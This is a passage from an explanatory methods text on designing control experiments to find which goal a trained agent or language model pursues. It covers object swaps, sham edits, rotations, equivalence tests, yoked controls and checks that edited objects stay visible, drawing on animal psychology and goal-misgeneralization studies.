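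Two routes can be the same length and still differ in ways that affect the agent's choice. If one begins with a step up and the other with a step down, an agent that tends to go up will favour the target on the first route, whatever that target is. Experimenters could look for two routes with the same turns and hazards, but it is often easier to swap the targets.

### Exchanging two objects

In an exchange, experimenters build two levels that are identical except that two objects have swapped places. Each object occupies the better place once, so averaging over the two levels cancels out any advantage of that place.

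Gandhi and colleagues adapted this design from a 1998 infant psychology study by Amanda Woodward. Infants aged 5 and 9 months watched a hand repeatedly reach for a ball on the left instead of a bear on the right. After the toys changed places, the infants looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear. The hand was moving in the familiar direction, so their surprise suggests they had expected it to pursue the ball. In the benchmark's version, an agent goes to the same object in roughly the same place eight times before the objects swap positions.

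The same design can test which goal an agent pursues. In an invented example, a gem is in one of two cells, X or Y, and a line is in the other. The agent always reaches one of the two objects. It chooses the gem 80% of the time when the gem is in X and 40% of the time when the gem is in Y.

| Level | Agent goes to X | Agent goes to Y |
|---|---|---|
| Gem in X, line in Y | 80% (gem) | 20% (line) |
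| Line in X, gem in Y | 60% (line) | 40% (gem) |
| Average | 70% | 30% |

The gem's average share is (80 + 40) / 2 = 60%, or 10 percentage points above an even split, while cell X's average share is 70%, or 20 points above. An object's location therefore affects the agent's choice twice as much as its identity does. An experimenter who ran only the first level would have seen the agent choose the gem 80% of the time and probably concluded that it was strongly attracted to gems.

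There is also a quick way to see which matters more. Let x₁ be the share of runs in which the agent goes to X when the gem is there, and x₂ the share when the line is there. Then

effect of place = (x₁ + x₂)/2 − 0.5,

effect of identity = (x₁ − x₂)/2.

The effect of place exceeds the effect of the gem by x₂ − 0.5. So if the agent favours both X and the gem, place matters more whenever the agent still goes to X in over half of its runs after the gem is moved elsewhere. In the example, it does so in 60% of runs. With 100 runs per level, that is only two standard errors above 50%, so the ranking of the two effects would be less certain than their existence.

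The calculation works only because the agent always reaches an object. Suppose instead that the agent reaches the gem in 40% of runs when the gem is in Y, the line in 20% and neither in 40%. The gem's shares are still 80% in X and 40% in Y, but X's average share falls to 50% and Y's is 30%. The gem now leads the line by 40 points on average (60% to 20%), while X leads Y by only 20. The object's identity therefore matters more than its position, and the agent may find Y hard to reach. Experimenters need to record all three outcomes (gem, line and neither), as Brown and Young did.

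An exchange balances the places but doesn't show why the agent prefers one. Cell X may be nearer, on a familiar route, or where the target always was in training. If X is so much easier to reach that the agent chooses it 100% of the time on both levels, a real preference for gems won't show. Exchanges are therefore most informative when the two cells are also equally far from the agent.

The method also assumes that moving from X to Y affects both objects alike. This assumption fails if the gem blends into the background in Y but the line doesn't. Experimenters can check it by putting identical gems in both cells. If the effects of place and identity add up, the agent in the example should go to X in about 70% of those runs. A very different result would mean that the advantage of X depends on which object is there.

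### Sham edits

Any edit can make a level look less like those in training, and the agent may be reacting to the unfamiliarity. Experimenters can test for this with a sham edit, which changes an irrelevant object by the same amount as the real edit changes the target. The name comes from sham surgery, in which patients in a control group get the incision but not the treatment.

Suppose an agent reaches the coin on 90% of unedited levels, 50% of levels where the experimenters moved the coin 20 squares, and 75% of levels where they moved a crate 20 squares instead. If the effects are additive, unfamiliarity accounts for 15 of the 40 percentage points lost and the coin's new position for the other 25. Some of those 25 points may be due to difficulty, because the crate levels don't control for the coin becoming harder to reach.

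A suitable irrelevant object is hard to find. If the coin was always at the end in training but crates could be anywhere, a moved coin is new to the agent and a moved crate is not. A fair sham needs an object whose position was as fixed as the coin's. Many games have no such object, so experimenters may have to add one before training, such as a flag that always stands in the same spot. The object must also stay off the agent's route, or moving it will change the layout.

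Another kind of sham keeps an object in view but removes its effect. In one scenario that Gandhi and colleagues use, an agent fetches a key to remove a barrier around its target. In some test scenes the barrier is gone, and in others it is still there but no longer blocks the target. An agent that fetches the key whenever it sees a barrier would still fetch it when the barrier blocks nothing, but an agent that only wants the target would go straight to it in both kinds of scene.

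Arghal and colleagues used a similar control when they edited GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity. They copied activity from a run on one grid into a run on another where the agent or the goal was in a different place, so that a different move was best. Copying all layers at once always changed the model's move, while copying a single layer never did in 456 attempts. To check whether copying changed the move just by disrupting the model, they also copied activity between grids where the same move was best. The model's move stayed the same in all 144 cases.

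### Removing the object

Experimenters can also remove an object and see whether the agent still takes the same path. If it does, the object probably wasn't the reason for that path. Arghal and colleagues did this in one of three tests with keys.

In the first test, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model had to fetch a key to open it. It reached the goal in all 100 runs. The second test, described earlier, had a key but no door, and the model picked up the key in 17% of runs. The third test used a grid with two equally short routes to the goal and a useless key on one of them. Arghal and colleagues ran the model 100 times on this grid and 100 times on a copy without the key.

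With the key present, the model picked it up in 67.3% of runs, and Arghal and colleagues conclude that the key biased the model towards that route. Whether that follows depends on how often the model passed through the key's square in the copy without the key. Comparing 67.3% with 50% isn't enough, even though the routes are equally short, because a model that tends to start by going right, for example, might take one route most of the time without a key.

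Arghal and colleagues had the runs needed for this comparison, but they list the control's pickup rate as not applicable and don't report which route the model took in the control runs. If the model passed through the key's square in 65% of control runs, the key made almost no difference. If it did so in 40%, the key attracted the model in roughly another quarter of runs. Exchanging the key's position, so that it lies on each route in half of the runs, would also cancel out any preference for one direction.

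They do report two other comparisons with the control:

- The model reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it. With about 100 runs each, this difference has a standard error of about 6 points, so it could easily be due to chance.
- The paths with and without the key had an average overlap of 65.6%, measured as the squares that both paths visited divided by the squares that either visited. Arghal and colleagues see this as a sign that the key changed the model's behaviour substantially.

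The overlap is hard to interpret without knowing how much two runs on the *same* grid overlap. Suppose there are two routes of 12 squares each, and they share four squares. Two runs on the same route overlap completely, and two runs on different routes share 4 of 20 squares, or 20%. If a model chose between the routes at random with equal probability, two of its runs would overlap by 60% on average, with no key involved. Comparing pairs of control runs would provide the baseline.

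The 17% in the second test also leaves open why the model pursued the key at all. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. But their instructions for these grids explained at some length how keys open doors, and stressed that the model must fetch the key first if a door blocks its path, so the model may have been misapplying those instructions. Experimenters could distinguish the two explanations by replacing the key with a symbol that the instructions describe as having no effect, or by keeping the key and stating that the grid has no doors.

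Removing an object can also change the agent's options. Gandhi and colleagues include a scene in which walls surround the object an agent has always preferred, and the agent goes to the other one. An observer can't tell from this choice whether the agent's preference has changed. The same choice is surprising when both objects are within reach.

### Rotating and reflecting the level

Experimenters can also transform the whole level, which preserves all the distances and walls. Arghal and colleagues tested four transformations on their 300 grids:

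- reflecting the grid
- rotating it by 90 degrees
- transposing it, which turns rows into columns
- swapping the start and the goal.

Arghal and colleagues compared the model's results on each original grid with its results on the transformed version. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether the positive and negative ones balance. None of the transformations significantly changed how often the model reached the goal or what share of its moves were optimal (p-values from 0.179 to 0.949, effect sizes from 0.006 to 0.109). The researchers conclude that the model's behaviour depended on task-relevant information and not on incidental features of a grid.

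Swapping the start and the goal is the least exact of the four. The path is equally long in both directions, but the wrong turns are different. A maze may branch repeatedly near one end and have a single corridor at the other, so an agent starting in the corridor reaches the branches later and closer to its goal. This matters less in a maze without dead ends. The swap also had the largest effect on the model's accuracy, though this could well be due to chance (p = 0.179).

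A rotation or reflection also changes any goal that refers to a direction or a fixed place. Mirroring a maze with cheese in the top-left corner moves the cheese to the top-right. The mirrored maze is a fair control for an agent that seeks cheese, but a distinguishing level for one that seeks the top-left corner. These transformations are even harder to use in CoinRun, because rotating a level would change the direction of gravity, and reflecting it would put the coin on the left, where a character that runs right will never find it.

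### Directional habits and reading order

An agent may favor certain directions even when its goal has nothing to do with direction. Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte (2026), in *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability*, tested nine language models on text grids, showing each model only a small part of the grid at a time. They found a consistent tendency to move up and right, which was strongest in the weaker models and when the task was to explore without a target. On the easiest grid, models often got trapped in the upper-right corner, repeating the same moves, sometimes for 100 steps or more. They revealed only about 30–45% of the grid, compared with 54% for random moves. Most models trained to reason before answering were less affected, and GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B revealed the whole grid.

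Sandfuchs and colleagues used three fixed layouts, so rotating them by 180 degrees would be a useful follow-up. If the layout causes the model to get stuck in the upper right, the model will get stuck in the lower left after the rotation. If the cause is the model's habit, it will still get stuck in the upper right, which now contains the original lower-left corner.

A habit may also be tied to a word instead of a direction. *MaRiO* (2026) describes a test of models that process both images and text. The experimenters changed which compass word stood for forward, left, right and backward. Some models changed their answers to match, but others kept favouring the same words regardless of their new meanings. To detect such a preference in a grid, experimenters need to rename the moves as well as rotate the level.

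Rotation also changes reading order. A language model usually receives a grid row by row, so a horizontal object appears as an unbroken run of symbols, while a vertical one is split across several lines. Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, gave GPT-4 pairs of visual puzzles that were identical except for a 90-degree rotation. In puzzles that required filling in part of an object, it solved 46 of 50 with horizontal objects and 1 of 50 with vertical ones. When the puzzles came as lists of objects instead of grids, it solved 48 of the horizontal puzzles and 49 of the vertical ones.

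Reading order still matters for models newer than GPT-4. *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve* (2026) compares ways of writing out a table as text for a model that has to look up one entry. On tables with 4 rows and 32 columns, accuracy was 8.0% when the text went row by row and 58.0% when it went column by column with a heading attached to each column. On tables with 32 rows and 4 columns, the row-by-row text did better, with 52.0% accuracy compared with 21.3% for the column-by-column text.

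### Showing that two levels are equally hard

Over all 16 table shapes in that comparison, the average accuracies were almost the same, at 34.0% and 36.4%. Averages can hide effects of rotation in a similar way. Suppose a model makes 95% of its moves correctly when the goal is to its right and 75% when the goal is to its left, and the goal is on the right in half of the grids. Reflecting those grids lowers accuracy by 20 points and reflecting the others raises it by 20, so the average change is zero.

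The signed-rank test has the same flaw, because it checks whether gains and losses balance. If the generator that Arghal and colleagues used favours no direction, their test would detect a left–right habit no more often than chance, however strong the habit was. GPT-OSS-20B moved perfectly on open grids, so it probably had no strong habit there, but the test can't rule one out on the harder grids. Experimenters can fix this by always subtracting the score with the goal on the left from the score with the goal on the right within each pair. In the example, every pair would then show a difference of 20 points.

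Even with properly sorted pairs, a non-significant difference isn't proof of equality. It means that the results are compatible with no difference, but if there are few pairs or the scores vary a lot, they are also compatible with a large one. To show that two sets of levels are equally hard, experimenters need an equivalence test, which works as follows:

1. Before running any agents, choose a margin, the largest difference in scores that would be too small to matter.
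2. Run an agent on both sets and calculate the average difference, with its 90% confidence interval.
3. Call the sets equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin on either side of zero.

This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, which rule out differences below the margin's lower limit and above its upper limit. With too little data, the interval is wide and the test fails, so a small experiment is not treated as evidence of equality.

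In the invented example below, the margin is 3 percentage points. The average difference is always −1 point, and the differences between paired levels have a standard deviation of 15 points.

| Pairs of levels | 90% confidence interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −5.7 to 3.7 | No | Not shown |
| 300 | −2.4 to 0.4 | No | Yes |
| 3,000 | −1.5 to −0.5 | Yes | Yes |

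With 30 pairs, the experimenters can't tell whether there is a difference, while with 3,000 they have found a real one that is too small to matter. Repeated runs on the same grid don't count as extra pairs, because they share that grid's peculiarities.

The acceptable mismatch in difficulty depends on the size of the effect the experimenters want to explain. If moving a coin lowers an agent's success rate by 30 points, a 3-point mismatch can account for only a tenth of the fall. If the success rate falls by 5 points, the same mismatch could account for most of it.

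To show that control levels are as hard as edited ones, experimenters should run a capable reference agent on both, because difficulty has to be measured without relying on the tested agent's behaviour. Arghal and colleagues ran the model they were studying, which is the right way to find out whether a transformation affects that model.

When levels differ in kind, a test of average equivalence can miss a large difference within one kind. In the comparison of table formats, the average difference was 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −0.2 to 4.9. The two formats would therefore pass as equivalent with a margin of 5 points, even though they differed by 50 points on the widest tables. Experimenters who suspect that direction, shape or distance matters should test each kind of level separately. This takes more levels because each kind needs enough pairs of its own.

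## What does a yoked control add, and when does it mislead?

Experimenters build a matched control level before the run starts, so they can't match events that the agent triggers during the run. This is a problem when an edit responds to the agent, such as a gem that jumps away as the agent approaches or a door that closes once the agent picks up a coin. A yoked control, which is designed for such cases, is a run that receives the same events at the same times as a paired experimental run, whatever the control agent does.

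### Kittens, dogs and shared events

Psychologists use yoking to separate the effect of an event from the effect of causing it. In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein attached pairs of kittens to opposite ends of a carousel. One kitten walked, and its movements carried the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same things. Only the kittens that walked learned to guide their movements by sight, so visual experience alone was not enough. The carried kittens, for example, did not reliably avoid an apparent drop.

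*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) describes a similar experiment that Martin Seligman and Steven Maier published in 1967. The dogs were paired, and each had a panel beside its head. When one dog pressed its panel, the electric shock stopped for both. The yoked dog's panel had no effect, so that dog got the same number of shocks as its partner, each just as long, but couldn't end them. A day later, both dogs went into a box where jumping a low barrier ended the shock. Dogs that had controlled the shocks learned to escape as well as dogs that had never received any, but most of the yoked dogs did not learn.

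The experimenters needed the unshocked dogs to tell whether having control had helped one group or lacking it had harmed the other. A goal test likewise benefits from a third run with no events, because it shows what the agent does when left alone.

### Edits that respond to the agent

Suppose we don't know whether an agent in a maze is seeking a gem or the end of a corridor. The experimenters make the gem jump five squares away whenever the agent comes within three squares of it, and the agent turns to follow after 72% of the jumps. It may be pursuing the gem, or it may turn towards anything that moves.

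A sham edit that replaces the gem with a grey block may not control for the jumps if the block, like the gem, jumps only when the agent approaches. An agent with no interest in blocks may never set it off, so the experimenters would be comparing a level with several jumps to a level with none. Making the block jump every 10 steps would guarantee some movement, but it wouldn't guarantee the same number or timing of jumps as the gem. The gem's jumps depend on the agent's path, so nobody knows their number or timing until the run is over.

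The door poses the same problem because it closes when the agent takes the coin. An agent that takes the coin on step 8 faces a closed door for nearly the whole run, while one that takes it on step 40 has had plenty of time to go through first. A control level with the door shut from the start matches neither run.

### Recording and replaying the events

A yoked version of the gem test could work as follows:

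1. Run the agent on the experimental level. Record the step on which the gem makes each jump, the square it leaves and the square it enters.
2. Copy the level with the same walls and starting position. Put a grey block in place of the gem and switch off the rule that makes it react to the agent.
3. Run the same trained network on the copy. Move the block on the recorded steps and to the recorded squares, wherever the agent is.
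4. Let every run last equally long, so that both agents receive all the events. Decide in advance what happens if the agent is standing on a square that the block is due to enter.
5. Repeat this on many levels and treat each pair of runs as one observation.

The jumps in the copy carry no information about gems, because the level has no gem and the agent's approach doesn't trigger them. How often the agent follows the block therefore suggests how much of the 72% comes from attraction to movement.

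The control could be useless if the copy keeps the gem and only the rule is switched off. If the agent always chooses the same action in the same situation, and nothing in the level is random, the replay will reproduce the experimental run exactly. The two runs can differ only if the experimenters change something else, such as the object, the starting position or the random draws behind the agent's actions.

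Replayed events can also coincide with the agent's behaviour by chance. *Effects of adaptive scaffolding on performance, cognitive load and engagement* describes this problem in trials of educational games, where one player gets help suited to their needs and a yoked player gets the same help. If both players happen to need the same thing, the help suits the yoked player too, which shrinks the contrast between the two conditions. In the maze, the block may jump just as the agent reaches it, so experimenters should count how often that happens.

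### Church's objection

In 1964, the psychologist Russell Church argued that individual differences can produce a systematic gap between yoked groups even when control over the events has no effect. Willner (1978), in *What does the headless cockroach remember?*, applies the argument to pairs of headless cockroaches in which both animals receive shocks whenever the trained animal's leg touches salt water. The trained animal can stop the shocks for both by lifting its leg, but the control cannot stop them by lifting its own.

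In an invented example, no animal learns, and a shock makes the leg rise by reflex for 9 seconds in strong responders and 1 second in weak ones. As soon as the trained animal's leg falls, it and its yoked control both receive another shock.

| Trained animal | Yoked control | Time between shocks | Trained animal's leg is up | Control's leg is up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 9 seconds | 100% | 100% |
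| Strong | Weak | 9 seconds | 100% | 11% |
| Weak | Strong | 1 second | 100% | 100% |
| Weak | Weak | 1 second | 100% | 100% |

If all four pairings are equally common, the trained animals keep their legs up 100% of the time and the controls 78%. The trained animal gets a shock whenever it needs one to keep its leg up, but the control gets shocks only at those same times, which can be too rare to keep its own leg up. Testing more pairs would measure this 22-point gap more precisely but wouldn't remove it.

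Willner also found a difference in difficulty that could be mistaken for memory. Cockroaches retrained soon after their first training received fewer shocks than before, but their legs were still partly raised, which made the task easier. Once he adjusted for how long the leg had been touching the water just before retraining, the time since training no longer had a significant effect.

In *Bias in Avoidance-Yoked Eyelid Conditioning Comparisons*, Cormier (1974) tested Church's argument with 228 rabbits. Some rabbits could avoid a shock by closing an eyelid in time, and their yoked partners could not. Cormier tried several versions of the design, including ones that matched the rabbits before yoking them, had them exchange roles, or yoked a rabbit to itself. He concluded that bias caused the difference between avoidance and yoked rabbits, and that it might also explain differences in other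 yoked experiments.

These remedies don't all work equally well in the invented example:

- Matching removes the gap. If strong responders are paired only with strong ones and weak with weak, every leg stays up.
- Exchanging roles doesn't remove it. In a mixed pair, the weak animal's leg is up 100% of the time when it is the trained animal and 11% when it is the control, while the strong animal's is always up.
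- Self-yoking, in which each animal receives a replay of its own earlier shocks, removes the gap as long as the animal's reflex stays the same.

Another remedy is to give all the animals the same final test. *Metaplasticity and behavior* describes an experiment on learning in the spinal cord of rats. The researchers adjusted the shock until it produced an equally strong leg movement in every rat, and set the contact electrode at a depth of 4 mm for all of them. Every rat could then control the shock. They performed equally well at first, but rats that had controlled earlier shocks learned faster than rats that had received none, and previously yoked rats failed to learn. Differences in responsiveness at the time of the test are therefore unlikely to explain the differences in learning.

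In *Brain Architecture of Punishment Learning*, Gregory, Diefenbach and colleagues (2026) used each of eight mice as its own yoked control. Two levers appeared in turn for five minutes each, and pressing either could bring food. Every eighth press on the first lever also brought a shock. The experimenters recorded when the shocks came and replayed them while the second lever was out, whatever the mouse did. The mice pressed the first lever less, but their preference for the second did not fall, so the shocks alone can't explain the change. However, the replay always came after the recording, so the mice may have been more used to shocks by the time the second lever appeared.

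An agent that knows the rules of its level could take a similar test. Suppose a language model reads in its instructions that picking up a coin closes the door to a gem, and the coin lies beside its route. If the model prioritizes the gem over the coin, it has a reason to leave the coin until later. In the yoked run, the instructions say that the coin doesn't affect the door, and the door closes only if it closed in the experimental run, and on the same step. A model that passes up the coin only when taking it would close the door is probably pursuing something behind the door. An agent with no memory that acts only on the current image can't take this test unless the image shows which rule applies.

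### Yoked learners in machine learning

Schulz points out that copying a model removes the individual differences behind Church's objection, because both copies are identical when the experiment begins. Copying also improves on self-yoking in animals, because a trained network with fixed weights and memory cleared between runs doesn't get tired or used to shocks.

A brief search found no published test of an agent's goal that used a yoked level. The closest work in machine learning uses yoking to study how agents learn.

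Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, modelled their "tandem" experiments on Held and Hein's kitten experiment. An active agent played Atari video games and learned from the results. A passive agent trained on the same data in the same order but chose none of the actions that produced it. Both agents had the same kind of network, with different random starting weights.

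The passive agents generally failed to learn adequately from data that was sufficient for the active ones. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in over 75% of the situations the active agent encountered, on average across 57 games. Ostrovski and colleagues think the main reason is that the active agent rarely takes actions it considers bad, so the data contain few examples of those actions and the passive agent may overrate them. The passive agent can't correct this mistake by trying the actions itself, as an active agent would. In support of this explanation, passive agents did better relative to active ones when the active agents took more random actions.

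Different starting weights can't be the whole explanation. In another version of the experiment, Ostrovski and colleagues trained one agent and then copied it. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy continued to train on the original's data. The copy's performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games, even though it started with the same weights as the original and often played almost perfectly at first.

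These experiments test how well two agents learn when both train for the same game score, not which goals they pursue. They still show why experimenters should yoke an agent only after training it. An agent that learned passively may miss a coin because it lacks skill, so it would make a poor control for an agent that learned by acting.

Schulz yoked eight pairs of copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, in a game where the model answers A or B twice. In each pair, one copy earned a reward 90% of the time for answering "B, then A" and 10% of the time for any other answer. The yoked copy received the same rewards as the first, whatever it answered. Both copies then learned a new task, and the copy that had controlled its rewards learned faster in every pair.

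Although the two groups received equal rewards, the copies with control gave the rewarded answer in 4,039 of 4,096 plays and the yoked copies in only 634, so they had practised different answers. Schulz found that training further copies on the answers of the copies with control, without their rewards, reproduced much of the benefit. He therefore ran a second experiment in which both copies in each pair trained on the same prewritten answers and received the same number of rewards. The copy whose rewards depended on the answers still learned faster in all 16 pairs.

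Yoking leaves similar gaps in animal research. *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension* discusses experiments that reward animals for varying their behaviour. Yoked animals receive the same rewards whether or not they repeat themselves, while the experimental animals earn nothing when they repeat themselves. The yoke controls for how often and how late rewards come, but not for the effect of losing a reward, which is known to make behaviour more varied at first.

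### When the events miss the agent

One thing yoking leaves unmatched in a goal test is the agent's position. The gem jumps only when the agent is within three squares, but the replayed block jumps wherever the agent is. Suppose the agent follows the gem after 72% of its jumps and the block after 40%. Distance could account for nearly all of that difference, which would make it weak evidence that the agent is pursuing the gem. For example, the agent might have been within three squares for half of the block's jumps and followed 70% of those, but followed only 10% of the rest, when it was farther away.

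This resembles Church's objection, since the events suit one member of the pair better than the other, even when the two are identical copies. Looking only at nearby jumps can reveal the problem but doesn't properly correct it, because the agent's own behaviour determines which jumps are nearby. The comparison may therefore select runs in which the agent was already heading for the block.

Schulz removed the difference in practice by fixing the copies' answers. Experimenters can't fix the agent's actions throughout a goal test, because those actions are the result they want to measure. But in a simulator they can keep them identical until the event. They start with a level that contains a gem and a grey block side by side, save the simulation and the agent's memory just before the gem is due to jump, and continue from that point in three ways:

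- The gem jumps and the block stays.
- The block jumps the same distance in the same direction, and the gem stays.
- Neither moves.

The agent has the same history and position in all three continuations. If it leaves the gem to follow the block about as often as it follows the gem, movement explains its behaviour better than an interest in gems does. If it takes the gem when the block jumps and follows the gem when the gem jumps, it is probably pursuing the gem. The third continuation, in which nothing moves, shows where the agent was going anyway. For example, an agent heading for the end of the corridor might turn at that point in any case.

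Each saved point gives a clean comparison for only one event, because the agent's paths may diverge afterwards, and it would again be in different places when later jumps occur. For a long series of events, experimenters can save the experimental run before each jump and branch it there, or accept a yoked replay and report the agent's distance from each event.

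## How do you check that an edited object is still as visible?

An agent's choice between a gem and a grey block is evidence of its goal only if the agent can see both. Experimenters can easily misjudge this because they often watch a much sharper image of the game than the agent receives. A published test of whether agents generalise by colour or by shape had this problem.

### The line that disappeared

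Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes, rewarding it only for reaching a yellow diagonal line. The line's position varied between mazes, so the agent couldn't learn to go to a fixed place. For the test, they replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, both placed at random. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it took the gem 89% of the time (n = 102). The researchers concluded that it had generalised by colour rather than shape.

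Ramanauskas and Şimşek later looked at the images the agent had received. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and then shrinks it to 64 by 64, so each pixel of the agent's input replaces 64 original pixels. The largest mazes were 25 squares wide, so each square was only two or three pixels wide in the input. In a sample of 100 levels, the line was missing from the agent's input about half the time, and the gem about 20% of the time. Objects that did appear covered one to four pixels.

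The gem's yellow also differed slightly from the line's yellow, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it. These flaws made the gem less like the training target and the red line more like it, so they probably worked against the reported result.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek call the result relatively weak because the agent often couldn't see the red line at all. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Imagine an agent with no preference, which heads for whichever object it can see and picks at random if it sees both or neither. If the gem is visible in a share v_g of levels and the line in a share v_l, the agent takes the gem in a share

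0.5 + (v_g − v_l)/2

of runs. With v_g = 0.8 and v_l = 0.5, that is 65%.

The 89% also leaves out runs in which the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Langosco and colleagues don't mention leaving out runs in which the gem blocked the way to the line. If each kind of blockage occurred in 10% of levels, dropping only the first would raise the indifferent agent's share from 65% to 69%. The standard error of the 89% is about 3 percentage points, so the missing lines and the exclusions strongly favored the gem but probably don't explain the whole result.

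### Repairs and a thousand new agents

Ramanauskas and Şimşek fixed several problems with the test before repeating it. They redrew the line and the gem in eight pure colours, with the red, green and blue channels each either fully on or fully off. They also used the small mazes described earlier, in which a square is about 13 pixels wide and both shapes are clear in the agent's input. Because these mazes have no dead ends, the agent can always reach one object without crossing the other.

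Like the original agent, the first agent they trained preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Most of the first 100 agents did too, although several navigated well without preferring either.

The results changed when the experimenters changed the colour of the line. Many agents preferred a green line to the yellow gem, and some lost much of their skill at navigating when the line was blue. A simple preference for colour over shape can't explain these changes, because neither a red line nor a green one is yellow.

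Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose that each agent learned to detect the yellow line mainly through one color channel. Pure yellow combines red and green light, so either channel would have worked in training, and which one an agent came to rely on was arbitrary. An agent that relies on the green channel can detect a yellow gem but not a red line on a black background, so it takes the gem. An agent that relies on the red channel detects both.

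The backgrounds also affected the results. The original mazes had patterned textures whose colours were unevenly spread across the channels, which made some objects easier to detect in one channel than in another. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines against the yellow gem became much more alike. Between a red line and a green line, about as many of these agents preferred red as green, and many had no strong preference. Retraining with a new random seed could therefore reverse the apparent preference.

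If the channel explanation is right, agents that prefer the green line to the red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line, and they generally did. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56), a fairly strong relationship that still leaves much of the variation unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned about shape as well as colour.

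Shape probably matters more than the channel explanation suggests. A green line and a yellow gem are equally bright in the green channel, so an agent that relies on that channel alone has no reason to favour either colour. Many agents nevertheless chose the green line, and its shape is an obvious possible reason. Other results point the same way:

- Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered a white gem and a yellow line to the 512 agents mentioned earlier, which had learned to reach a white line. Only one highly capable agent strongly preferred the gem, which had exactly the right colour.
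- They trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel could reveal it. They expected these agents to have no ambiguity to resolve. But given a yellow line and a red gem, about half of the agents pursued each, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they can't explain why.

Agents trained on yellow lines therefore still usually take a yellow gem over a red line after the repairs. If the designers wanted an agent that collects lines, this is still goal misgeneralization. But the results no longer support the claim that such agents generally put colour before shape, because the preference depends on the colour of the line, the background and the random seed. Brown and Young, whose agents saw larger images, found that shape tended to matter more than colour.

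The repairs changed the objects, the mazes and the rules for ending an episode at once, so the new experiments don't show how much the missing lines contributed to the original 89%. Running the original agent only on levels where both objects appear in its input would test that directly.

### Five checks, in order

Experimenters can catch most of these problems before interpreting an agent's choices. The first four checks need no agent, and the fifth needs only short runs.

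1. Inspect the actual input. Save the image exactly as the network receives it, after all cropping and shrinking. For a language model, list the tokens, the units of text that the model processes. Arghal and colleagues wrote their grids so that every square was exactly one token, which prevents a goal symbol from merging with its neighbours.
2. Count the object's pixels. Draw each level with the object and without it, process both images as the agent's input, and count the pixels that differ. A count of zero means that the agent can't see the object on that level.
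3. Measure the contrast in each colour channel. For the pixels that differ, subtract the value without the object from the value with it, and keep the sign, because an object darker than its background looks different from a brighter one.
4. Test line of sight and time in view. This matters if the agent sees only its surroundings or a moving part of the level. Count the steps on which the object is in view along a planner's shortest path, not along the agent's own path.
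5. Put the object in the level alone. If the agent reaches it about as quickly as it reached its training target, the agent can detect it.

Experimenters can check the line of sight with a method Arghal and colleagues tried in their hidden grids. It uses Bresenham's algorithm, a standard graphics method, to draw a straight line of squares from the agent to each nearby square, and treats that nearby square as hidden if a wall lies on the line. The timing of the view can matter as much as its length. An agent without memory has to see the gem at the point where the routes to the two objects separate, so ten steps of clear view before that point won't help it.

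Before the test begins, experimenters can remove levels that fail the first four checks. To keep the comparison fair, they should apply the same rule to both objects, such as requiring each to cover at least four pixels. They should then check that the remaining levels still match in difficulty, because a pixel rule will remove more large mazes than small ones.

The third check would have revealed a remaining imbalance in the repaired mazes. The table gives each object's contrast in the red, green and blue channels, in that order, out of a maximum of 255. The grey here is 128 in every channel.

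| Object | On black | On grey |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line or gem | +255, +255, 0 | +127, +127, −128 |
| Red line | +255, 0, 0 | +127, −128, −128 |
| Green line | 0, +255, 0 | −128, +127, −128 |
| Blue line | 0, 0, +255 | −128, −128, +127 |

Against a black background, the yellow gem has contrast in two colour channels and the red line in only one, so an agent that went to the brighter object would take the gem. The red and green lines have the same total contrast but in different channels. A single brightness figure would not show this difference, which matters to an agent that relies on one channel.

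Against a grey background, every object stands out by almost the same amount in every channel. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek used grey backgrounds, the difference between the red-line and green-line tests disappeared, as they expected. But far more agents lost their skill at navigating, which replaced the visibility problem with a capability problem.

The fifth check can change how a result should be interpreted. Suppose an agent reaches a yellow gem alone in 5 steps and a red line alone in 60, about as many as a random agent would need. Choosing the gem over the line is then no evidence that the agent prefers yellow to line-shaped things, because it has shown no sign of responding to red lines. If it reaches each object alone in 5 steps, the choice is much stronger evidence. Ramanauskas and Şimşek ran a version of this check by pairing a yellow line with a black gem on a black background,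 where the gem was invisible.

### How small is too small?

Counting pixels shows whether an object is in the input, but not how many pixels a particular agent needs to see it. *Psychlab* (2018) provides an early way to measure this, using a set of psychology experiments on a simulated computer screen. People and agents can take the same tests, which makes it easier to compare them, according to Google DeepMind's *Open-sourcing Psychlab*.

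The acuity test uses the Landolt C, an optician's symbol shaped like a ring with a gap. The agent has to report which way the gap faces as the ring gets smaller or fainter. If it gets at least 75% of trials right at the next level of difficulty, that level becomes the new standard, and if it gets fewer than half right, the test becomes easier. Experimenters can plot accuracy against size to find the smallest ring the agent reliably recognises.

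The researchers tested UNREAL, a reinforcement learning agent whose input was 84 by 84 pixels. It recognised small rings less well than a human viewing the same low-resolution images. It was also worse than the human at moderate contrast, but better at the lowest contrasts. The only human tested was an expert observer and one of the researchers, so the exact gap isn't very informative. But the human's performance shows that the images contained information the agent failed to use. The researchers suggest that the network may lose fine detail when it reduces the image between its layers. They conclude that an agent's acuity can't be inferred from its input resolution.

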